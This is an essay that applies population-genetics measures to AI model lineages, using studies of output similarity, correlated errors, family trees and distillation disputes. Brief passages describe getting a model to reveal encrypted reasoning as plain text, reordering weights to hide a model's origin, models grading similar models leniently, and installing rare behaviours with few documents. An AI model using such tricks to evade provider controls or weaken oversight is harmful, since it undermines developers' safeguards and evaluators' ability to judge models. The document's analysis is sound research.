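Only a third of the variation lies between developers, even though each of them runs a single file. The rest comes from the deliberate randomness in models' word choice. If every model always gave its most common answer, A and C would produce "cat" and B would produce "dog", so diversity within developers would be 0 and the index would be 1. Copies inherit the probabilities in the table, not the individual answers, so the index can be well below 1 even when all the copies in each deme are identical.

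The index can also be low when developers have nothing in common. Suppose each of the three developers spreads its answers evenly over five animals that the others never name. Two answers from one developer differ 80% of the time, and two from the whole pool differ 93% of the time, so the index is only 0.14. The index therefore needs to be read together with the rates of agreement.

### Open-ended prompts

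In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests from real users, such as writing a motto for a web page. They collected 50 answers per model to each request and converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Identical embeddings have a similarity of 1, and unrelated texts score near 0.

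Jiang and colleagues give detailed results for 25 of the models. When one model answered the same request several times, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 had an average similarity of 0.82 with a Qwen model and 0.81 with GPT-4o, although each of the three models comes from a different company.

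These figures give a rough estimate of the index if we treat each model as a deme and replace $H$ with average dissimilarity (1 minus similarity). The published distribution implies an average similarity of about 0.86 within a model, or a dissimilarity of 0.14. Dissimilarity between models is 0.18 to 0.29, so the index is roughly between 0.2 and 0.5.

A follow-up with newer models gives both figures directly. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, asked six Anthropic models, five OpenAI models and four Google models for metaphors on 12 topics, with 50 answers per model and topic. Average dissimilarity was 0.191 within a model and 0.341 in the whole pool, so

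$$F_{beh} = \frac{0.341 - 0.191}{0.341} = 0.44.$$

By topic, it ranges from 0.36 for travel to 0.52 for time.

If developers are the demes, the index is lower than 0.44 unless all of a developer's models have the same average answer, because differences among those models count as variation within a deme. If models from the same developer were no more alike than any others, about a seventh of the variation among models would still fall between the three developers by chance, giving an index of about 0.06. The published averages don't show where in this range the true value lies.

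High similarity scores can also exaggerate how much models agree. Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Their median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, compared with 0.11 for answers to unrelated requests. Much of the similarity between models therefore comes from answering the same question in the same language and style. But some real likeness remains, since 61% of pairs of answers in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests scored above 0.8, compared with only 20 to 32% of the pairs with different ideas.

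For each request, Jiang and colleagues also looked for the 50 most similar answers among the 1,250 from their 25 models. On average, these came from about eight models. All 50 would come from one model if the models' answers did not overlap. If the models were interchangeable, the 50 would be like a random pick, which Schaeffer and colleagues calculate would come from about 22 models.

The index alone can mislead when answers vary little. Time has the highest index of the 12 topics, but there is little variation to divide up. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each answer compared time to. Among the answers from their own 15 models that offered a single metaphor, 85% compared time to a river. Two of these single-metaphor answers picked at random use different metaphors in only about 27% of cases.

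The river metaphor goes back at least to Heraclitus, so the models may all have learned it from people. Comparing the models with human writers could test this, but neither study has a usable human sample. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one through crowdsourcing but suspected that most of the submissions came from AI.

A model's usual answers are also only part of what it can produce. When Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to act as a poet known for startling imagery, average dissimilarity in the pool rose from 0.341 to 0.443 with no change to the weights. Any value of the index therefore applies only to the set of prompts used to measure it.

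### Agreement on wrong answers

Good models agree on factual questions because they are right, so agreement alone is a poor measure of how alike they are. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts only the questions that both models in a pair got wrong. It uses multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards, Hugging Face's and Stanford's HELM.

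| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer, average pair | 42% | 60% |
| Same wrong answer if models guessed at random | 13% | 33% |
| Increase if both models have the same developer | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |

The last row adjusts for accuracy and, on Hugging Face, for features such as size and architecture. In a third test, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fit 30 jobs. Their errors relative to human ratings were also strongly correlated, but sharing a developer made no clear difference.

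For HELM, the adjusted figures give a developer-level index. At average accuracy, two models gave the same wrong answer 60.2% of the time if they came from different companies and 62.3% if they came from the same one. The chances of different wrong answers are therefore 0.398 and 0.377. HELM covers 15 companies, and if each has equal weight, the pooled value is 0.397. The index is

$$\frac{0.397 - 0.377}{0.397} = 0.05.$$

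The same calculation for Hugging Face, assuming many developers, gives 0.11. The result would be 0.24 if models from the same developer always shared an architecture and models from different developers never did.

These low values don't contradict the prediction for copies, because Kim and colleagues compared different models from the same company, including different sizes and generations. Two copies of one model would agree every time if they always gave their top answer. The low index shows that a company's models are only weakly similar in their mistakes.

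Something other than the transfer of whole models between developers must make their models alike. If migration explained the similarity, putting 0.05 into Wright's formula would give about eight migrants per developer per release, which is impossible if each developer has only one file to replace.

Accuracy may help explain why models make the same mistakes. On HELM, two models that were both one standard deviation above average in accuracy gave the same wrong answer about 74% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 52% for two models one standard deviation below average. That difference is about ten times the effect of sharing a developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Its measure of similarity adjusts for accuracy, counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and uses the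 probabilities that models assign to each option.

The adjustment matters because accurate models often agree even if they are unrelated. For example, on questions with four options, two independent models that are each right 90% of the time agree about 81% of the time, while two that are each right half the time agree 33% of the time.

The study also found that models grading other models' answers favor models similar to themselves. In one experiment, Google's Gemma 2 27B graded roughly 8,700 answers from each of 38 models. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking others, less accurate models got inflated scores, because a wrong answer counted as correct whenever both models had made the same mistake.

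Shared errors matter in practice, whatever causes them. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the firms ranked applicants independently and at random, about 0.3% would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been a poor fit for every firm, but if one model underrates an applicant, the next may do the same.

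### Likeness by descent and likeness by convergence

Two models can give the same answer because one descends from the other or both descend from a third. They can also learn it from the same public text, or reach it separately because it is correct or tempting. Only descent affects $N_e$ when it is measured as a coalescence time. Eight developers that never copied anything from one another would have an infinite $N_e$, even if their models gave identical answers to every exam question.

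Shared wrong answers are better evidence of common descent than shared right ones, but models can also converge on wrong answers independently. Suppose a four-option question has one tempting wrong answer that attracts three quarters of all mistakes, while the other two wrong answers split the rest. When two models that err independently both get the question wrong, they would choose the same answer about 60% of the time, which matches the average agreement rate on HELM. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers may be closer to the truth and therefore attract more accurate models.

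Rare mistakes are much better evidence of descent than common ones, so a test for descent should give most weight to errors that few other models make. Suppose a fine-tune keeps 80% of its parent's answers and otherwise answers like a random model. The fine-tune and its parent are then only about 1.3 times as likely as two unrelated models to share a mistake that 75% of models make, but about 40 times as likely to share one that only 2% make.

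Even without this weighting, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 stand out on HELM. Both models got about 22% of the questions wrong, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of these. Their answers differed on only about four of some 3,000 questions. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models. Common descent, or an error in the leaderboard's records, seems far more likely than convergence.

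Models trained on similar text can be very alike even if none descends from another. *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (Spiro, 2026) describes a companion study in which GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made forecasts on 568 questions from the website Metaculus, and their errors had a correlation of 0.77. The models were also biased on much the same topics as human forecasters had been before ChatGPT existed. This suggests that the models learned these biases from human writing, in which case the correlation is weak evidence of borrowing between the three developers.

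Convergence also occurs in the design of models. Spiro lists 14 architectural features, such as attention, that were each invented three to five times by different research groups. When Spiro counted only inventions with different fields of application and no shared authors, the total for attention fell from five to four. Even these inventions may not have been fully independent, since AI researchers read one another's papers.

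### Family trees from outputs

Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, tried to reconstruct descent from outputs with a measure that the geneticist Masatoshi Nei developed for populations. They treated each model as a population, each fragment of text as a gene, and the model's possible continuations as the gene's variants. If two models give continuation $i$ with probabilities $p_i$ and $q_i$, their similarity on one fragment is

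$$S = \frac{\sum_i p_i q_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i p_i^2 \, \sum_i q_i^2}}.$$

With many fragments, one adds up each of the three sums over all of them before dividing. The genetic distance is $-\ln S$.

The numerator is the chance that an answer from one model matches an answer from the other, and the denominator adjusts for how varied each model's answers are. In the example with three animals, developers A and C have a similarity of 0.99, while A and B have 0.26. Developers that never give the same answer as each other have a similarity of 0, however varied their own answers are, so this measure avoids one of the problems with the behavioral index.

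Yax and colleagues used the text that models generate to infer how 111 open models and 45 closed ones are related. They sampled 32 continuations from each model for each of 128 fragments of mathematical text, and compared only the first four characters of each continuation because models split text into different units. They then repeated this with computer code. The method mostly grouped models into their known families. It also recovered the correct family tree for five fine-tunes descended from Mistral 7B, though with code it put the root in the wrong place.

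But the method can't reliably distinguish descent from other causes of similarity. The OPT and Pythia families and one of the Falcon models appeared close together, although different developers had trained them separately. Yax and colleagues attribute this to training data, since all three drew on versions of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. On code, Falcon 7B looked closer to Falcon 40B, which the same developer had trained from scratch, than to its own fine-tuned version.

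The way a model receives text can affect how similar it looks to other models more than its ancestry does. Two copies of Mistral 7B did not look similar when Yax and colleagues gave one the bare text and reached the other through a chat service, which adds its own markers. They therefore analyzed the two kinds of access separately. Hidden instructions could also account for part of a large distance between two companies' chat products.

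The distances also predicted how well models did on standard tests. When Yax and colleagues left out one family at a time and predicted its scores from the others, the correlation between predicted and true scores averaged 0.68. This is useful for estimating a new model's abilities with little compute, but it also suggests that two models may look related partly because they are about equally capable.

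### Comparing the weights

When weights are public, comparing the numbers at the same positions in two models' files is a more direct test for descent. Models that start from different random numbers should show almost no correlation, even if they learn the same facts. With a million weights, chance correlations would typically be around 0.001.

Fine-tunes of the same base model should look very different from this. Suppose two developers each change the base model's weights by 10% of their typical size, in unrelated directions. The correlation between their models would be 0.99. If the changes were as large as the original weights, the correlation would be 0.5, which is far above chance. Two models can arrive at the same answer independently, but a match across millions of arbitrary weights almost certainly comes from copying.

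This comparison works only if the models have the same architecture and their internal units are in the same order. Reordering the units doesn't change a model's behavior, so someone could do it to hide the model's origin. A careful test would therefore match up the models' units first, as Gilestro did before merging independently trained networks.

Comparing weights also misses habits that a model picked up from a rival's outputs. Unusual errors that both models make are better evidence of these. Outsiders can compare only the outputs of closed models, so they also depend on what developers disclose about the models and data they built on.

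## What passes between developers, and how often lineages end

The formulas for developers need two kinds of rate: how often a trait crosses from one developer to another, and how often a developer drops its own lineage for someone else's. No one publishes either, so both have to be estimated from indirect evidence. The evidence is best for weights, because people who build on an open model often do so in public. Most numbers on data come from companies that accuse their rivals of taking it, and there are hardly any on techniques.

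### Family trees of open models

People who upload a model to Hugging Face can tag it with the model it derives from. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, used these tags to draw family trees from 1.86 million models. One tree starts with IBM's Granite model and has 147 members in five generations. Granite has 18 children. Thirteen are quantizations, which store the same weights with less precision, and only two of the 18 have descendants. A few other trees are nearly 40 generations deep.

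The most useful figures for effective size are in a table of how often each family relationship occurs. There are 191,072 pairs of a parent and its fine-tune, and about 120 million pairs of fine-tunes with the same parent. Since there are about 18.3 billion ways to pick two of the 191,072 fine-tunes, two random ones share a parent with probability 0.0066, or 1 in 152. In an ideal population of size $N$, that probability is $1/N$. So going one step back, the 191,072 fine-tunes have an effective size of about 152. (This is an illustration based on the published counts, and Laufer and colleagues do not calculate it themselves.)

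In 40,922 cases, or 21% of fine-tunes, the parent was itself a fine-tune with a recorded parent. The other 79% come directly from a model that isn't a recorded fine-tune, usually a base model. This supports the earlier assumption that most customized versions leave no descendants.

The figure of 152 covers all kinds of models, including image and speech models, so it would probably be lower for language models alone. Laufer and colleagues could count only the links that people had logged, so they treat different sizes of the same Qwen model as separate families, although one developer made them all. Because merges were much rarer than other ways of deriving a model, the haploid formulas suit this population fairly well.

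Laufer and colleagues also found that fine-tunes of the same parent had more similar descriptions than a fine-tune and its parent did. Random, independent changes would have the opposite effect, so people seem to change models in similar directions. But the comparison uses tags and documentation, some of which software fills in automatically, so it doesn't show that the models behave alike.

According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), only 7% of downloads on Hugging Face go to models two or more derivations away from an original.

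### The default parent changes

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 prominent open language models and the new models derived from them. Alibaba's Qwen family was the parent of 1% of new derivatives in January 2024 and 69% in February 2026. Meta's Llama peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%.

If Qwen accounts for 69% of new derivatives, two chosen at random will both come from Qwen about 48% of the time. Such a pair shares a developer, and probably much of its data and methods, but not necessarily a parent file, because the Qwen3 generation alone has 66 models.

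These shares also give a rough idea of how often people who build on open models change families. The share of new derivatives not based on Qwen fell from 99% to 31% in 25 months. If the same people had built models throughout and nobody had left Qwen, about 43% of those not yet using it would have had to switch each year. But newcomers who started with Qwen could explain much of the change, in which case few existing lineages ended.

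Actual use can shift even faster. On OpenRouter, a service that sends requests to many models, Chinese models' share of the text processed by leading open models rose from 2.8% to over 70% in 14 months. Lambert and Brand had data on only the top ten open models for each month, so the figures leave out less-used ones. Hugging Face also counts a large company's deployment as a single download if the company downloads the model once and runs it privately.

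*US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers are also building products on Chinese open models. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples. The Record's article on their report, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, lists the models' attractions as low cost, easy customization and good performance.

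Most of these companies never had a base model of their own, so adopting Qwen or Kimi added a deme rather than ending a lineage. The founder of that deme already had many other descendants. As with the eight newcomers in the earlier example, this raises $n$ without adding a separate line of descent.

### What the accusations count

Developers often train small, cheap models on the outputs of their own large ones. This kind of distillation moves nothing between demes. The current disputes are about distilling a competitor's model, and they usually involve a Chinese company distilling an American company's model.

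In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). It later made a similar accusation against Alibaba in a letter to US senators (Constantin, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, 2026). In September, OpenAI accused Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, of distillation. Johnson explains in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) that users copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation and got the model to write it out as plain text in another. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks* describes a smaller campaign against Google's Gemini.

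| Source of the text | Accused recipient | Reported volume |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges |
| Claude | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million exchanges |
| Claude | MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges |
| Claude | Alibaba | Nearly 29 million exchanges, April to June 2026 |
| OpenAI's models | Moonshot, for a "core cluster" of the activity | 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users on July 24 and 25, 2026 |
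| Gemini | Not named | Over 100,000 requests in one campaign |

On September 8, 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of taking billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from American models. The companies are DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the campaigns go back to at least late 2024. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies listed which models each company had used. They said DeepSeek had drawn on Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok, so its data would have come from four foreign lineages.

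China's Ministry of Commerce replied that the accusations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a neutral and widely used technique. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the accusations an attack on the country's AI development. None of the six companies answered requests for comment.

The evidence behind the accusations varies. Anthropic said it had identified the laboratories through network addresses, payment patterns and account details that matched the public profiles of staff. OpenAI gave no technical evidence for naming Moonshot, as Johnson points out, and said it was unclear whether all the activity was connected. American officials claimed in July that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was a product of distillation, but researchers objected that nobody had shown any evidence for this (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

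Documents written by the recipients are harder to dispute. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, job advertisements and other records. In a 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples to train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. In 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. Neither institution responded to Reuters.

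Model-written text does pass from American to Chinese developers, but the Reuters documents don't show how much of it ended up in models that people use, since a research paper may describe an experiment that never led to a product. The review also looked only at Chinese records, and distillation is common elsewhere, so it can't show whether Chinese developers distill more than others.

### Why exchanges are not a migration rate

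For one trait of one model, $m$ is the chance that the trait descends from another developer's model. When the trait arrives through data or techniques, $m$ is the $d$ of the earlier formulas. A count of exchanges shows how much text left the source, but it is a poor measure of how much of the recipient's behavior descends from it.

Suppose each exchange contained 2,000 useful tokens. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would then total 26 billion tokens, which is 0.13% of a pretraining corpus of 20 trillion tokens but 26% of a set of 100 billion tokens used in a later stage of training. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would total 300 million tokens, or 0.0015% of the pretraining corpus and 0.3% of the later set.

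Distillation matters most in the later stages of training, according to Lambert in *How distillation is used today*. Developers use text from stronger models in midtraining, and in the fine-tuning that follows, to start off a model's reasoning. Lambert thinks this is why the output of some Chinese models identifies them as Claude. Lambert considers the number of exchanges attributed to DeepSeek very small, and thinks they were probably used to get an internal model started or to run a small experiment.

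If another developer's model identifies itself as Claude, that is good evidence of inheritance, because few developers would teach their model this on purpose. But it is only one habit, and the model may have picked it up from conversations with Claude that people posted online.

Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* notes that most of what people now call distillation is training on text the teacher has generated. In the original form, the student model learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word. In the number-list experiments, training on generated text carried hidden preferences only weakly between unrelated models, so it may pass on visible skills much better than hidden traits.

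The rare-mistakes test for common descent could turn shared behavior into a rate. Suppose a source model has many rare habits, and a share $b$ of these turn up in a typical unrelated model by coincidence. If the recipient has a share $x$ of them, and its previous release had no more than an unrelated model would, then

$$m = \frac{x - b}{1 - b}.$$

For example, if the source has 500 rare habits, an unrelated model has 10 of them and the recipient has 60, then $x$ is 0.12, $b$ is 0.02 and $m$ is about 0.10. This $m$ is an average for rare habits in that release, and a useful skill that the recipient set out to copy could have a much higher rate. The estimate would be too high if the source and recipient had learned some of the habits from the same web pages.

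Anthropic's account contains no measurement like this, and neither does OpenAI's, as far as Johnson's article shows, so there is little evidence to settle the disagreement between the American and Chinese sides about $m$. The US advisory calls distillation the core of how the six companies build models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All of these sources have an interest in the answer, because a high $m$ supports the case for restrictions and a low one gives Chinese developers more credit for their own work.

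Whatever its size, the flow is lopsided and follows the newest models. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This is more like followers copying one leader than like Wright's island model.

Weights mostly move the other way, from Chinese open models to American products, so a trait that began in one American company's model can end up in another's product. Suppose a habit has a 10% chance of passing from an American model to a Chinese one through data, and a 50% chance of surviving when a second American company fine-tunes the Chinese model. The second company's product then has a 5% chance of inheriting the habit from an American competitor whose model the company never used.

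### Techniques and the people who know them

Some techniques have already reached fixation. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and almost every large developer now uses it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models as innovations from OpenAI and Google, and suggests that the developers with the most computing power tend to make such discoveries.

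Reasoning models show how fast a technique can spread between developers. OpenAI previewed o1, which works through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025 and published the method. Four months is about the time between releases at the fast end of Lo and Zhao's range. The chance that a widely visible success reaches another developer within one release is therefore probably close to 1, though part of the speed may reflect independent work that had already begun.

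This example is a poor guide to less visible techniques. OpenAI showed what o1 could do, so competitors knew there was something to find. They would have no such clue about a small improvement in how a developer cleans its data, and would probably learn of it only from a paper or a new hire.

The most obvious way for unpublished methods to spread is through staff changing employers, but there seems to be no good estimate of how many spread this way. Epoch AI reports that leading developers often poach researchers from one another, and that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek after adjusting for purchasing power. It also reports that the vast majority of Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there. So researchers and their knowledge probably move more freely among American developers than from American developers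 to Chinese ones.

A secret is much more likely to reach a competitor if many people know it. Suppose 5% of a developer's researchers leave for competitors each year and spread evenly over seven of them. If five people know a technique, it has about a 3.5% chance of reaching a particular competitor within a year. If 500 people know it, the chance is 97%. This assumes that everyone who moves takes the technique along, which contracts and loyalty may prevent, and that the new employer wants it.

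### Barriers to exchange

American companies try to keep competitors from training on their models. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict this in their terms of use, and Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. The rules are hard to enforce. Anthropic describes resellers that spread requests over many accounts and replace any that it bans, including one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

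Blocking most of the traffic may not stop most of the inheritance. If Anthropic had blocked 99% of MiniMax's 13 million exchanges, 130,000 would still have got through. Gilestro's example of a rare behavior that 250 documents could install suggests that this many exchanges would be plenty to pass on some traits. They may be far too few to pass on a broad skill such as programming, so blocking could reduce $m$ for skills without reducing it much for rare behaviors.

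The US agencies also suggested that companies subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. The Next Web objects that innocent customers would get worse answers without knowing it. The altered answers are also heritable, because a recipient that trained on them could pass a deliberate flaw to everyone who later built on its open weights, including American companies.

Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that cutting off distillation would be only a temporary setback, and would hurt independent laboratories more than large technology companies with their own data. If that is right, a barrier to distillation might well push developers toward more separate sources, and so preserve more variety.

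China proposed barriers of its own on October 16, 2026, with draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's October article *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, the draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology that is already public and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

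These controls would therefore not affect existing open weights, and companies could keep building on them. If China later held back its best new models, companies abroad would have to keep using old ones or switch to another model family.

The House chairs want a similar separation from the American side. They recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models as an alternative. They also warn that removing Chinese models later would take years. If many companies had to switch at once, and only a few American open models were good enough, they would rebuild from the same few sources. This would reduce the flow between the two countries but make the American companies' models more closely related.

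### Twelve lineages from 2023

The number of lineages that have ended gives a rough estimate of $e$. The table covers 12 developers that had trained their own base models by the end of 2023. "Continued" means the developer still builds new models on its own earlier work, though the new weights may not come from the old ones and the developer may take data from others.

| Developer | Models in 2023 | By December 2026 | Lineage |
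|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | GPT-6.2 | Continued |
| Google | PaLM 2, Gemini 1.0 | Gemini 4 | Continued |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Continued |
| xAI | Grok-1 | Grok 4.8; company absorbed into SpaceX | Continued |
| Mistral AI | Mistral 7B | Later Mistral models | Continued |
| Alibaba | Qwen | Qwen3.5 | Continued |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek LLM | DeepSeek V4 | Continued |
| Z.ai (then Zhipu AI) | ChatGLM | GLM-5.3 | Continued |
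| Meta | Llama 2 | Few Llama releases after Llama 4 in April 2025 | Unclear |
| Inflection AI | Inflection-2 | Microsoft hired its founders and most of its staff in March 2024 | Stopped |
| 01.AI | Yi | Gave up training very large models by early 2025 and turned to DeepSeek's | Rebuilt on another's weights |
| Character.AI | Its own chat models | Turned to other developers' open models after August 2024 | Rebuilt on another's weights |

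Most of the evidence that some lineages are continuing is recent. OpenAI announced GPT-6.2 in November 2026, and International Business Times UK compared Grok 4.8 with Claude Opus 5.5 the same month. Decrypt wrote about Gemini 4 in October, and *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) mentions GLM-5.3. Lambert and Brand cover Qwen3.5, Mistral's continued releases and Meta's shortage of new ones. Announcements and interviews from the time document what happened to Inflection and 01.AI.

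From the start of 2024 to early December 2026, the 12 lineages add up to about 28 years of observation, if we stop counting each one when it ends and treat Meta's as continued. In that time two developers rebuilt on another's weights, so

$$e \approx \frac{2}{28} \approx 0.07 \text{ per year}.$$

The estimate is very uncertain because it is based on only two events. If replacements happen at random and independently, the 95% interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.26 per year. If Meta had also switched to another developer's weights in 2025, the estimate would be 0.11 per year.

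Inflection's case is different because nobody refounded its lineage from elsewhere. Its loss reduces $n$ by one, like the permanent loss of a salmon population from a Baltic river. If it also counted as a replacement, $e$ would be 0.11 per year (interval 0.02 to 0.31).

The choice of developers probably matters as much as the statistics. The list contains famous names, and some are famous because they survived. DeepSeek was obscure in 2023, and someone drawing up the list then might have left it out. Many smaller developers also trained a base model that year, and their lineages have probably ended more often. But Inflection and Character.AI may come to mind partly because they ended dramatically. The bias toward survivors seems larger, so 0.07 is more likely too low than too high for developers in general.

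It could also miss secret replacements. A developer of closed models could start from someone else's open weights and sell the result under its own brand, and outsiders would have no weights to compare. This is probably rare among the largest developers, which have the money to train from scratch and whose models are ahead of the open ones.

The formula for common ancestors also assumes that a developer that gives up its lineage picks a new one at random. The choice seems not to be random, because developers can adopt only open weights, and most people who adopt them choose the same few families. If two developers each picked a family in proportion to its share of new derivatives in February 2026, both would pick Qwen 48% of the time. If each picked one of 11 other developers at random, they would make the same choice 9% of the time. A low $e$ can therefore reduce the number of separate lineages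 faster than the formula implies.

### Character.AI changed its models before it changed hands

Character.AI lets users talk to invented characters. It first used its own models. In August 2024, Google hired its founders and licensed its technology. The company said then that it would make more use of other developers' models, and it later relied mainly on fine-tuned open models. The service kept its name, characters and users, but the models behind them now came from another lineage.

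The company itself announced its bankruptcy two years later, on October 12, 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval. Character.AI promised in its announcement of the sale that the service would keep running and that user data would go to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of people under 18.

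So the end of the lineage and the end of the company were separate events. A count based on bankruptcies would put the replacement in 2026, about two years late, and would miss 01.AI, which only changed its strategy. The bankruptcy need not replace any models, since the buyer can keep running the current ones. By contrast, xAI kept developing Grok after it became part of SpaceX in February 2026.

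The user data could preserve part of a lineage whose weights are gone. Old conversations contain text that earlier models wrote, and if the buyer trains a new model on them, that model may pick up some of the earlier models' habits. Whether the buyer can do this depends partly on the law. TechSpot reported in November that 42 state attorneys general had objected to a sale of users' chats.

### Rough ranges for each channel

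The ranges below are chances per year. At one release a year, they are also the chances per release. At four releases a year, a yearly chance of 0.07 becomes about 0.018 per release.

| Channel | Rate | Yearly range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights: a developer with its own base models switches to another's | $e$ | 0.01–0.26, best estimate 0.07 | Two switches among 12 well-known developers |
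| Weights: a company already building on open models changes families | $e$ | 0–0.5 | Guess from the shares of new derivatives |
| Data: a given habit passes from a source whose text the recipient uses heavily | $m$ | 0.01–0.5 | Guess; the public record counts exchanges but not inherited habits |
| Techniques: a published method with an obvious benefit | $m$ | 0.5–1 | Guess, mainly from the spread of reasoning models |
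| Techniques: an unpublished method | $m$ | 0.01–0.9 | Guess; depends on how many people know it |

Only the estimate for developers with their own base models comes from counting real events. The range for data spans a factor of 50. A developer could narrow it by training the same model with and without a competitor's text and counting the habits that changed.
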